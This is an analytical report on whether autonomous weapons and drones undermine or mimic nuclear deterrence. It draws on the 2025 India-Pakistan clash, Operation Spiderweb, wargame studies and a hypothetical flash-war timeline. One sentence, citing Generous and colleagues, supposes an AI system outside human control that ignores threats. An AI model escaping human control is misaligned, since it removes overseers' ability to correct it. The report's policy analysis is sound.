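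Red lines are less clear for machines than for soldiers. Governments have decades of experience interpreting the killing of a pilot, but much less experience of how a rival will react to losing an expensive drone. Targets can also be ambiguous. Trinkunas and Lin point out that some satellites, sensors and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If country A orders a swarm of drones to destroy every radar in a region, they may attack one that country B needs for nuclear warning. B could take this for the start of a nuclear attack, even though A meant only to protect its aircraft.

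Autonomous weapons give leaders less time to decide. Trinkunas and Lin argue that people under intense time pressure rely more on mental shortcuts and depart from careful calculation in systematic ways. A leader with three days can consider whether an attack is worth a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, but one with three minutes may follow his first impression or the recommendation on the screen. Slower warfare would give advisers a chance to correct their leaders, though it would not make those leaders perfectly rational.

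Autonomous weapons most threaten the condition that each side controls its own forces, because nobody has to approve each attack. A leader can limit the weapons' area, targets and operating time in advance, but may be unable to recall them if the communication link fails. Suppose A launches 1,000 autonomous weapons, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting something that provokes nuclear retaliation. The total risk of provoking retaliation is about 1 percent, enough to cancel the expected gain from the larger attack in the earlier calculation. To show that the error rate was that low, A would need about 300,000 realistic trials without such a mistake.

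A leader who understood this risk would probably call off the attack, so unreliable weapons can sometimes make a state more cautious. But Horowitz expects early users to trust these weapons too much, and a leader who did would go ahead with the attack.

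## What happens when drones are used against nuclear-armed states?

No drone attack on a nuclear-armed state has led to the use of nuclear weapons, even when the drones destroyed bombers built to carry them. This is consistent with claim 1, that nuclear MAD caps any war in which states use autonomous weapons. But there are few cases, people controlled most of the drones, and sometimes only one side had nuclear weapons.

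| Case | Who had nuclear weapons | What happened to or with drones | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strait of Hormuz, June 2019 | United States | Iran shot down an American surveillance drone | An American cyberattack, but no airstrikes |
| Black Sea, March 2023 | United States and Russia | A Russian fighter collided with an American drone | Diplomatic protests |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Both | Each attacked the other with drones | A ceasefire after four days |
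| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Russia | Ukraine attacked Russian bombers | Conventional attacks on Ukraine, and the war continued |

Mutual destruction can explain restraint only where both sides have nuclear weapons. The United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Iran in 2019, nor did Russia from Ukraine in 2025.

### Four days between India and Pakistan

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, using cruise missiles, glide bombs, artillery and some munitions delivered by drones. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India deliberately avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, and evidence supports up to four.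 India said it had lost no pilots.

The drone war began the following night, when Pakistan apparently sent drones towards 15 places in India. By 9 May the Indian government had counted several hundred attacks. The drones did very little damage, and Indian newspapers described most of them as cheap and basic, perhaps meant to clutter radar screens and expose air defences.

On the morning of 8 May, India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, reportedly with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions. India claimed to have neutralised a radar in Lahore, while Pakistan admitted to four injured soldiers and "partial damage" to equipment. Both sides sent more drones that night. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports that Pakistan attacked 36 Indian locations in this second round.

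The Harpy is an autonomous weapon. The Harop, a newer version, can also send video to an operator who chooses the target, and India has not said publicly how it used them. The Stimson Center knows of only one earlier case in which a nuclear state used air power on another's territory, a smaller India-Pakistan clash in 2019. If the reports about the Harpy are right, India was therefore probably the first nuclear-armed state to attack another's territory with autonomous weapons. India described its attack as "in the same domain, with the same intensity" as Pakistan's, so it does not seem to have regarded autonomy as a separate threshold. There is little public evidence about how Pakistan's drones found their targets.

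Drones also made it harder for the two sides to agree on who was retaliating. Pakistan denied sending any on the first night, so many Pakistanis saw India's reply as a new, unprovoked attack. India thought it was responding in kind, but it hit targets in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities, after Pakistan attacked much smaller cities.

The fighting became much heavier on the night of 9–10 May. Pakistan used larger one-way attack drones and short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, and India struck at least 11 military sites with cruise missiles, other long-range weapons and drones. Pakistan's earlier drones had done almost no damage, but an Indian air marshal said afterwards that their "relentless attacks" had persuaded India's leaders to strike "where it would hurt".

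One of India's targets was the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad, just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center found no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear facilities. But Christopher Clary, a political scientist, warned in a Reuters report that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended.

On 10 May the two armies' directors of military operations agreed a ceasefire over their hotline. Vice President JD Vance had phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, the evening before, because American officials saw a high probability of "dramatic escalation". India hit Nur Khan about five and a half hours after that call, so American pressure did not stop the fighting immediately. The Stimson Center thinks the United States played a major part in the final hours, though its role is much debated (South Asian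 Voices, 2025). The conflict killed fewer than 200 people. Shelling and gunfire in Kashmir killed more than 50 of them, and possibly most.

### Operation Spiderweb

Three weeks later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with quadcopters it had smuggled into Russia in parts. Its agents hid the drones under the roofs of several wooden cabins, about 36 in each, and hired Russian drivers to truck the cabins to the bases. The drivers apparently didn't know what they were carrying. As each driver neared a base, he got a phone call telling him where to stop. The cabin's roof then opened by remote control and the drones took off.

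Ukraine says it used 117 drones. Each carried a payload of just over three kilograms and reportedly cost about $2,000, or about $234,000 in total. They were meant to attack five bases, but one truck caught fire on the way, and at another base the drones burned only grass. The most distant base they hit, Belaya in Siberia, is 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine.

Ukraine's claims about the damage are much larger than other people's estimates.

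| Source of the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 | No separate figure |
| Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council | No separate figure | At least 13 |
| Two American officials, speaking to Reuters | About 20 | About 10 |
| The War Zone, a defence news site | No separate figure | 10 or 11 bombers |

Some of the gap arises because a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it, but the American officials also counted only half as many hits as the SBU. Russia confirmed damage at two bases without giving a number. Ukraine claimed to have hit 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers, while the Financial Times estimated that around 20 percent of the operational long-range fleet was damaged or destroyed. Even the lower figure is a serious loss, since Russia no longer makes the two types of bomber that Ukraine destroyed.

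The drones were probably not autonomous weapons. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said each had its own pilot, and the pilots seem to have controlled them over Russian mobile phone networks. According to Ukrainian accounts, the SBU also trained software on old bombers in a Ukrainian aviation museum, so that a drone could recognise an aircraft and steer towards its weak points if the pilot's signal lagged or dropped. This resembles the target lock that Ukrainian pilots use at the front. The software may have chosen some aircraft by itself after a pilot lost contact, but nobody has published evidence of how often it took over.

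Russia's official nuclear policy allows for a nuclear response to attacks that would undermine its nuclear forces, as the Russian website Pravda.ru pointed out the next day. Vladimir Putin told President Trump on 4 June that Russia would retaliate, but it did so with conventional missiles and drones. It also moved many of its bombers to more remote bases. Despite this nuclear restraint, Russia's conventional attacks remained large. Zelenskyy said Russia attacked Ukraine with 1,567 drones and 56 missiles on the night of 13–14 May 2026.

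Russian leaders may have worried about how the United States and its allies would react to a nuclear strike, or may have seen little to gain from one. The operation left Russia's missile submarines and land-based missiles untouched, so Russian leaders had no urgent reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate. But Russia's nuclear weapons had failed to prevent the attack, even though it targeted some of the aircraft that carry them.

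### Drones that nobody avenged

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack. Trump emphasised that "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference" (quoted in Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones*, 2022). The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes American restraint to the Global Hawk being a drone. Trump's explanation supports that, although he may have had other reasons to avoid a war.

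On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The US military said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone before one of them struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone. The United States released video from the drone and summoned the Russian ambassador, but it did not retaliate militarily. Fear of nuclear war may have contributed to this restraint, since each country could have destroyed the other. But the United States had also responded with restraint to Iran, which had no nuclear weapons.

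Lin-Greenberg describes two incidents from 2015 that are unusually comparable because both involved Turkey and Russia in largely the same dispute. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Even then, Russia did not attack Turkey itself, which is a member of NATO.

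### What officers recommended in wargames

Lin-Greenberg tested the difference by running seven wargames with 28 participants who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, each playing a group of American military planners. In every game, the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that it was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

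All three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. Some members joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a crewed plane talked much more about punishing Katunia and recovering the bodies, and two of them sent forces into Katunia to do so. Still, all the drone teams wanted to discourage another attack, and most worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak.

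Seven games are a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance alone. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance of random assignment giving the crewed plane to exactly those three was 1 in 35. The wargames alone could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of four deaths, but Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

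The participants were Americans with military backgrounds. Elected leaders may care more about public opinion, and officials in other countries may judge losses differently. The participants also knew that no real lives depended on their decisions. Lin-Greenberg did not vary whether the rival had nuclear weapons, so his experiments cannot show how much more restrained such weapons would have made the participants.

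The experiments concern how a state reacts to losing a drone, which may be quite different from how it reacts to being attacked by one. A Pakistani commander whose radar has been destroyed by an Indian drone has little reason to be calmer just because the drone had no pilot. The experiments help explain the American responses in 2019 and 2023, but they are much less useful for understanding India and Pakistan or Operation Spiderweb.

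### Limited wars, or easier ones?

India and Pakistan provide the best evidence that nuclear weapons limited the fighting. Before they had them, the two countries fought full-scale wars, and in 1971 an Indian invasion helped East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh. In May 2025 neither side tried to take territory permanently, their navies did not fight, and their ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir. Nuclear weapons were not the only reason for this caution, however. Both sides kept crewed aircraft out of enemy airspace, which the Stimson Center attributes to their respect for each other's air defences.

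For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. She concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation. She argues that this confidence led them to take greater risks with conventional weapons, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. If she is right, nuclear deterrence kept the conflict below a certain level but encouraged both governments to escalate further within that limit.

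India's military responses to terrorist attacks have escalated. According to the Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*, India sent soldiers across the dividing line in Kashmir in 2016 and bombed a site in undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019. In 2025 it attacked more than 20 sites in four days. Drones can't explain how this trend began, and India opened its 2025 attacks mainly with missiles, bombs and artillery. Drones mattered more on 8 and 9 May, when they let both sides keep attacking without risking pilots.

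Operation Spiderweb is clearer evidence that drones make it easier to attack a nuclear state. Ukraine had no crewed aircraft or missile that could plausibly have reached Belaya. But Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than three years, so drones let it strike new targets rather than giving it a reason to start a war.

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, reports that he calls the increase in conflicts a "moral hazard", because leaders who see drones as cheap may get into more confrontations. Defenders also use force more readily against drones than against crewed aircraft. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonia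 in September 2025, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

Whether drones raise or lower the danger of nuclear war depends on whether they make each clash less likely to escalate by enough to offset the additional clashes they cause. If there are ten clashes in a decade and each has a 1 percent chance of becoming nuclear, the chance of at least one nuclear war is about 10 percent. If drones halve the risk of each clash but triple the number of clashes, that chance rises to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the example shows that Lin-Greenberg could be right about both effects and drones could still make nuclear war more likely.

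### Why so few cases settle so little

The Stimson Center counts only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. None became nuclear. If each had carried a 10 percent risk of doing so, there would still have been a 73 percent chance that none did. Three cases are therefore too few to show whether escalation is reliably limited or whether the fighting was dangerous and the states were lucky.

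May 2025 could have gone worse in several ways. On the last night, Pakistani leaders could have mistaken the strike on Nur Khan for the start of an attack on their nuclear command. A rumour also spread that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it and there is hardly any evidence for it, but such a false report could be very dangerous if it reached a frightened government during an attack.

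India's air defences may have done as much as restraint to limit the conflict. They stopped most of Pakistan's drones and probably many or all of its ballistic missiles. If one of those missiles had killed several hundred people at an airbase, Modi would have faced great pressure to escalate. India's aims were also limited from the beginning. It wanted to punish Pakistan and discourage further terrorism, and after its successful strikes on 10 May it could claim to have done so. Pakistan could point to the Indian jets it had shot down. Because both governments could claim victory, they had a good reason to stop fighting even apart from the risk of nuclear war.

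Fear of nuclear war was one reason for American diplomacy, so the effects of diplomacy and nuclear deterrence are hard to separate. On 8 May Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", but by the next day he was on the phone to Modi. If the danger of nuclear war led the United States to mediate, and its mediation brought about the ceasefire, then deterrence worked partly through a third country. That would be less reassuring in a war between the United States and China, because no outside power would have comparable influence over both.

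The cases are also a biased sample because they include only attacks that someone decided to make, usually in the belief that the conflict would stay limited. If a government cancelled a drone attack because its target had nuclear weapons, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The record may therefore understate how well deterrence works and include too few of the high-stakes disputes in which leaders would be most tempted to escalate.

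### Pilots, software and the next clash

Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that he does not know what will happen when "more drones are more autonomous". Some of his findings should still apply. Losing an autonomous drone should cause no more anger than losing a Predator, since neither carries a crew, and probably less if the drone is cheap. The moral hazard could be greater, because an attacker would need neither a crew nor a pilot for each drone. Operation Spiderweb reportedly used one pilot per drone. With reliable autonomous weapons, Ukraine could have attacked more bases at once.

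An autonomous attack may also be harder to interpret. When pilots choose each target, the victim can reasonably assume that each hit was intended. If a Harpy hit a nuclear warning radar, Pakistan would not know whether India had meant to attack it. India used such weapons in May 2025 without causing that kind of crisis, but a few attacks on radars are weak evidence of what a large autonomous force would do.

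The time between attacks may also have mattered, because it gave leaders hours to assess the damage, choose the next targets and take calls from Washington. A fairly quiet day followed India's first strikes on 7 May, and most of the later attacks came at night. If autonomous forces had responded to each attack as soon as they detected it, four days of exchanges might have taken place before Vance called.

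## Could autonomous weapons deter each other as nuclear weapons do?

Autonomous weapons could deter some attacks, but mostly by making those attacks likely to fail. For two countries to deter each other with autonomous weapons as they do with nuclear weapons, each would need enough of them to inflict unacceptable damage even after a first strike, and would have to convince the other that it would use them. No country has publicly shown that it has such an arsenal, and building one without nuclear, chemical or biological warheads would be very hard.

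### Proposals for an AI version of MAD

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, and his co-author Nicholas Zamiska write that the atomic age is ending and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I. is set to begin". The prediction appears in *The Technological Republic in Brief*, a manifesto based on their book (Fortune, 2026). The book quotes Alfred Nobel's opinion that only terror will ever prevent nations from starting wars. Karp and Zamiska have a commercial interest in their prediction, since Palantir sells AI to armed forces. They also exaggerate the change, because nuclear missiles can still destroy cities.

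Dahab's master's project, *The weaponization of artificial intelligence (AI) and its implications* (2019), gives more of an argument. Dahab proposes an "AI-MAD" arrangement alongside rules on military AI, and suggests two reasons it might work. Nuclear MAD might discourage AI attacks even if striking first is an advantage in cyberspace, and AI might strengthen cyber defences. Neither reason supports claim 2. The first relies on nuclear weapons, so it is a version of claim 1. The second is deterrence by denial, and better defences would make mutual destruction less certain.

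Jeremy Straub has studied something closer to an equivalent of MAD. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) reports that he considered swarms of autonomous drones that nobody can recall after launch. An attacker couldn't persuade the defender to recall them, which might make the threat more frightening. But the defender also couldn't recall them if it had launched them because of a false alarm.

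### A blockade that fires automatically

In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a country that guards a naval blockade with autonomous weapons. The country warns an approaching enemy that the weapons will fire at any foreign vessel within a set distance. The result depends on whether the weapons work predictably and whether the enemy knows it.

| | The enemy believes the weapons work | The enemy is unsure |
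|---|---|---|
| **The weapons work predictably** | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know what crossing the line will cause | Single-side uncertainty: only the defender knows that the threat is real |
| **The weapons are unpredictable** | Tripwire bluff: the threat works until the enemy discovers the weakness | Brinkmanship deterrence: neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of the four kinds. No officer has to decide to fire, so the enemy can't hope that someone will lose his nerve. Sacks therefore recommends testing autonomous weapons openly. He accepts that an unpredictable weapon may also frighten an enemy, but prefers openness, partly because a rival that sees one new weapon may assume that better ones are still secret.

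In this scenario the enemy approaches with crewed ships, but a cautious enemy would probably send an empty boat first. If the blockade fired, the enemy would lose only the boat and learn something about the blockade's range and reactions. If it didn't fire, the enemy would have exposed the threat as a bluff. Even a perfect blockade of this kind destroys only the ships that approach it and doesn't put the enemy's country at risk, so it is much closer to denial than to mutual destruction.

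### Drones in the Taiwan Strait

In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Masses of drones would delay the invasion for about a month while other forces arrived. This idea is probably one reason for the Pentagon's large drone budget.

The plan is deterrence by denial. China's leaders would hold back because they expected to lose their fleet and fail to take the island. It could work even if no American drone could reach the Chinese mainland, and neither country would need to be able to destroy the other.

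Suppose China sends 200 ships and needs 120 of them to arrive. The defenders launch 5,000 drones, China stops 80 percent of them, and half of the remaining 1,000 hit a ship. If it takes five hits to disable a ship, the drones disable 100 ships and the invasion fails. If China learns to stop 90 percent, the drones disable only 50, and 150 ships arrive. These numbers are invented, but they show how an arsenal that deters an invasion one year could fail to do so the next.

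Autonomous weapons are better suited to the sea than to land. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn points out that ships on the open ocean have no trees to hide behind and that warships look quite different from civilian vessels. China could make its forces harder to identify by carrying troops on civilian ferries. It could also use masses of its own drones against Taiwan's defences, so the technology doesn't automatically favour the defender.

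If drones did lead to a slow war with heavy losses, the prospect of one might discourage an invasion. Sochnyev, Wegener and Venislavskyy, in *Artificial Intelligence & Aggressive Intentions*, cite the political scientist John Mearsheimer's argument that expecting a war of attrition is the most effective deterrent. They also stress that no weapon has ever deterred an enemy without political will behind it.

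### How much destruction could drones threaten?

Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction because an attacker can kill more people by adding more drones, with few practical limits, and because the drones can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of a talk he gave, compares the swarms to chemical weapons and possibly to small nuclear weapons.

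A rough calculation shows what his argument requires. Expected deaths equal the number of drones, times the share that get past the defences, times the share of those that hit someone, times the deaths per hit. In this example, an attacker sends 10,000 small drones and each hit kills one person. The interception and hit rates below are assumptions.

| Target | Intercepted | Hit rate of the rest | Expected deaths |
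|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd with almost no defences | 10% | 70% | 6,300 |
| A city with some defences | 50% | 30% | 1,500 |
| A prepared city with most people indoors | 90% | 10% | 100 |

At the Pentagon's price of about $2,900 per drone, the attack would cost $29 million. The first two results would be mass killings by any ordinary standard. But the attack on the prepared city would kill only one person for every 100 drones, so whether such an attack counts as a mass killing depends heavily on the target's defences.

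In the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, which the AI researcher Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, a fictional manufacturer makes the much more extreme claim that $25 million of drones could wipe out half a city. At one drone per person, killing half the people in a city of one million on that budget would require drones that cost no more than $50 each and never miss.

Matching a nuclear arsenal would take far more drones. McNamara's analysts expected 100 one-megaton warheads to kill about 37 million people. In the city with some defences, each drone kills 0.15 people on average, so killing 37 million would take almost 250 million drones. That is more than 120 times the number Ukraine built in 2024, and it would cost over $700 billion at the Pentagon's price. Tiny drones at $100 each would bring the cost down to about $25 billion, which a rich country might be able to afford.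 Launching hundreds of millions of short-range drones near their targets would be much harder than paying for them, and people would take shelter after the first wave.

A threat smaller than nuclear attack, such as a drone campaign that killed tens of thousands of people or destroyed the power grid, might still deter leaders if Bundy was right that they dread losing even one city. It would deter much less if Brown was right that some would accept heavy losses.

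One objection to calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction is that an army can also kill thousands of people with enough artillery shells, which most people regard as conventional weapons. Kallenborn would answer that drones are easier to acquire and to use in huge numbers. He notes in an article for the Modern War Institute that Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But those drones were unarmed, and nobody was trying to shoot them down.

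Kallenborn's argument that swarms are inherently indiscriminate would weaken if software could reliably recognise soldiers, although an attacker could still tell the drones to kill everyone. Some critics also think the category "weapon of mass destruction" is too vague to be useful. Seth Carus, whom Kallenborn cites, found 20 definitions of the term within the US government. According to War on the Rocks, critics say that before the Iraq war the term made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones.

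The label could still have practical effects. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17 percent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 percent if the government used chemical weapons against its people. If the public came to see swarms as it sees chemical weapons, an attacker would have more reason to fear outside intervention. The threat of intervention would be a useful deterrent, though not a form of mutually assured destruction. Kallenborn expects swarms to make a poor strategic deterrent because there are so many ways to defend against them.

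### Where the two arsenals differ

| | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons without nuclear, chemical or biological warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | One warhead can devastate a city | Depends on how many weapons arrive and find a target |
| Defence | No reliable defence against a large attack | Guns, jammers, interceptors, decoys and nets |
| Visibility | Satellites can see silos and bomber bases, though not submarines at sea | Small drones fit in ordinary containers, and autonomy is in the code |
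| Cost | High, so few countries have them | Low enough for most countries and some armed groups |
| Attribution | The attacker can expect to be caught | Hard if the attack is small and the parts are common |
| Demonstration | A test shows the weapon's power without showing how to stop it | A demonstration may help a rival copy or counter the weapon |

The possibility of defence matters most, because stopping most drones can make an attack tolerable. If defences stopped 90 of McNamara's 100 warheads, the other ten would still kill several million people. The same success rate against 10,000 drones would let 1,000 through, and many of those would miss.

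Defences also make it hard to know when an arsenal is large enough. A state that relies on drones has no equivalent of McNamara's fixed number of warheads. If its rival raises the interception rate from 50 to 90 percent, the state needs five times as many drones to get the same number through. It may build them even if it does not want to attack, and its rival may see the build-up as preparation for war. Low drone prices make it easier for states to join such an arms race.

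Autonomous weapons do have one advantage as a retaliatory force, because an attacker would struggle to destroy thousands of drones in scattered containers. Russia, for example, failed to notice the cabins that carried Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb. Sacks describes a Chinese concept called "latent warfare", in which autonomous weapons wait near important targets until someone activates them in a war. Such weapons might survive a first strike well, but a government that found them near its bases would probably conclude that its rival was planning a surprise attack. The weapons could also share a software flaw, so a single cyberattack might disable many of them at once.

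Demonstrating an autonomous weapon is harder than demonstrating a nuclear bomb. A rival that watches a nuclear test learns that the bomb works but still has no way to stop it, whereas one that watches a drone exercise can record the radio signals, study the tactics and start building decoys. Sochnyev and colleagues describe a US Marine Corps test of an AI target detector trained to spot approaching Marines. It missed them when they hid in a cardboard box or disguised themselves with leaves. An enemy that knew about such a weakness could exploit it until someone updated the software.

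Sacks recognises this conflict between secrecy and deterrence and still favours openness. A country could reveal less by showing foreign observers the results of a test but not the software. The observers might then suspect that the test was staged, or that the weapon would fail against countermeasures that weren't tested. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a rival that can't tell whether a weapon is for attack or defence may assume it is for attack.

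### Do machines show resolve?

Deterrence can fail if either side is irrational or the enemy misunderstands the threat, according to *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It can also fail if the enemy thinks the threat is a bluff, and governments have good reason to bluff.

Governments traditionally show they are serious by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do. In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin. It was far too small to stop a Soviet invasion, but the Soviet Union would have had to kill American soldiers to take the city, and the American public would then have demanded a response. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that people are much less willing to fight over lost machines, so a battery of drones would not have had the same effect.

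The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that cheap weapons can make a threat more believable, because a country's enemies have more reason to think it will fight and keep fighting if war costs it little. Her article *Cheap fights, credible threats* draws on a survey of 259 foreign military officers and finds that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she was studying future uncrewed fighter jets, and her argument applies to countries with armed drones facing opponents without them. The survey can't show how leaders would react to a real threat.

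*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) explains when each side of this argument is right. Let *p* be a state's chance of winning a war, *v* the value of what it would win, and *c* the cost of fighting. The state is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* is positive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.8 and *v* is 10, so the expected gain before costs is 8. If the war would cost 12 in soldiers and money, it is not worth fighting, and a threat to fight it is a bluff. If drones reduce the cost to 3, the state would gain 5 on average, so the threat is credible.

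Now suppose the opponent can retaliate by doing 30 worth of damage to the state's cities. Drones reduce the state's total losses from 42 to 33, which is still much more than 8, so deploying them doesn't make the threat believable. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect states facing a strong opponent to keep using costly signals, including putting soldiers in danger. Sending soldiers might become an even stronger signal, because the state would be choosing to risk lives when it could have sent machines.

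This counts against claim 2, which concerns opponents able to do each other great harm. Cheap machines add most to the credibility of a strong state's threats against a weak one, and Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to make more threats over minor issues. Credibility is less of a problem when a state defends its own territory. Few people would doubt that Taiwan's forces would launch their drones at an invasion fleet, but China might be less sure that the United States would join in.

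### Attackers whom punishment does not reach

An attacker has little reason to fear retaliation if nobody can identify it. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI could produce weapons that are very hard to trace, or help an attacker spread false evidence. By contrast, they write, the United States could expect to identify the source of a nuclear attack using satellites and debris analysis.

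Doubt about who attacked weakens deterrence more when the threatened retaliation is mild. Suppose an attacker would gain 5 from an attack, and nuclear retaliation would do 100 worth of damage. The attacker's expected loss exceeds its gain if the chance of retaliation is above 5 percent. If the defender can retaliate only with drones that do 10 worth of damage, the chance has to be above 50 percent. In this calculation, a nuclear threat can therefore deter an attack despite much more doubt about the attacker's identity, although leaders may be unwilling to use nuclear weapons on uncertain evidence.

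Kallenborn thinks swarms will appeal mainly to attackers who don't mind being identified, because a swarm is hard to hide. That is plausible for thousands of drones crossing a border, but less so for a few dozen launched from a lorry inside the target country. Russia had an obvious suspect for Operation Spiderweb even before Ukraine claimed responsibility, but a country with several enemies might not know whom to blame for a similar attack.

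Armed groups are hard to deter even when everyone knows who they are, because many have no cities or industry to threaten. In January 2018, Syrian rebels launched ten crude drones at a Russian military base. Russia's nuclear weapons were useless as a threat against them. Russia said it had defeated the drones, while the Free Alawite Movement claimed the drones had destroyed an expensive missile launcher. According to the Modern War Institute article, there is little evidence for either account.

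Armed drones can hurt terrorist groups, but that isn't enough to change what the groups do. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) reports that Grieco and Hutto found armed drones to be poor tools for coercing terrorists. A group also has to understand what it must do to avoid an attack and believe that the strikes will stop if it does. Constant surveillance and frequent strikes give it little reason to believe that.

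Drones may give militant groups less political power than people fear. *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use* (Doctor and Walsh, 2021) concludes that militants use drones mainly for ordinary military purposes and can't regularly coerce governments with them. Cheap autonomous swarms could change that, but they are still very hard for most groups to build.

A leader who expects to lose power and die anyway has little reason to care about threats to his country. Autonomous weapons might threaten him more directly, since Kallenborn thinks swarms could be effective for assassination. But he would still gain little by backing down, and the threat might persuade him to attack first. Generous and colleagues add that an AI system outside human control might not respond to threats at all.

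Denial can still work against all of these attackers. A net over a parked aircraft stops a drone regardless of who sent it or whether they fear retaliation. The weakness of denial is that a government has to protect every valuable target, because an attacker needs to find only one unprotected.

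## Could automated forces start a war that nobody chose?

Automated forces could probably start an exchange of fire that no leader wanted, although there is no documented case of this between enemies. Turning that exchange into a long war would almost certainly take human decisions as well. Deterrence can influence those later decisions, but it has little effect on the first few minutes. This weakens claim 1, that nuclear MAD caps any war in which states use autonomous weapons.

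### What deterrence cannot reach

Deterrence works by changing what leaders expect their decisions to lead to. Threatening to destroy ten cities instead of one might change a leader's mind, but it won't make a missile battery's software less likely to misread a radar track.

Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate attack is 2 percent and the chance of an accidental one is 1 percent, for a total of about 3 percent. If stronger threats cut the chance of a deliberate attack to 0.2 percent, the total falls to 1.2 percent. Accidents then make up more than 80 percent of the remaining risk, so further threats would barely reduce it.

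Threats affect the risk of accidents indirectly. A government that fears an accidental war may keep its drones away from a rival's ships. But if it also fears a sudden attack, it may let those drones fire sooner, which makes an accident more likely.

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could contribute to starting a war. The first is automated self-defence, which could in effect leave the decision to a machine, for instance if autonomous aircraft from two countries reacted to each other or software answered a cyberattack. A "flash war" would start this way. The second is decision-support systems, which could shape the judgement of leaders who still made the final choice. Experiments with language models mostly concern these systems.

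### A flash war, step by step

In a flash war, automated systems respond to each other so quickly that serious fighting breaks out before a commander can intervene. In a hypothetical example, countries A and B both patrol a disputed strait and let their software act in self-defence.

| Time | What happens | Rule the software follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One of A's drones loses its satellite signal and drifts towards a ship from B | None, because this is a fault |
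| 5 seconds | The ship's software mistakes the drone for an attacker and aims a targeting radar at it | Target anything that approaches like an attacker |
| 8 seconds | Another of A's drones fires a missile at the radar | Treat a targeting radar as the start of an attack |
| 30 seconds | The ship shoots down the missile and both drones, and alerts B's fleet | Report any attack to every ship |
| 1 minute | B's fleet shoots down ten more drones | After an attack, treat all of A's drones nearby as hostile |
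| 2 minutes | A's network fires missiles at B's fleet and kills 30 sailors | Counterattack after losing more than five drones in a minute |
| 4 minutes | A's commander receives the first report | Tell a person about any major incident |

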